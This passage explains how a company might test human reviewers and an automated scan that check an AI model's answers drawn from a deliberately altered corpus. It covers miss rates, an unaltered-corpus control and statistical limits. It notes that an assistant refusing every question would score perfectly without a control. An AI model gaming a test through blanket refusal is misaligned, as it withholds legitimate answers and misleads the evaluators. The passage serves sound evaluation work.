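In the table, the reviewers approved 18 of the 30 errors that reached them without a warning, so giving them better independent checks could help more than adjusting the search. If the scan separately flagged 15 of the 60 errors, the company would also know that the scan misses three quarters of errors like these. The reviewers should know that they are taking part in an exercise, but not which answers are wrong.

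The testers also need to ask the assistant the same questions with an unaltered copy of the corpus. Every warning, refusal or rejected answer in this test is a false alarm. Without this comparison, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

A test of 60 questions can't show that a system is safe. Even if the reviewer caught all 60 errors, about 5% of errors of the same kind could still get through, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. The result also applies only to the model, search settings and prompt tested, so the company should repeat the test whenever one of them changes.
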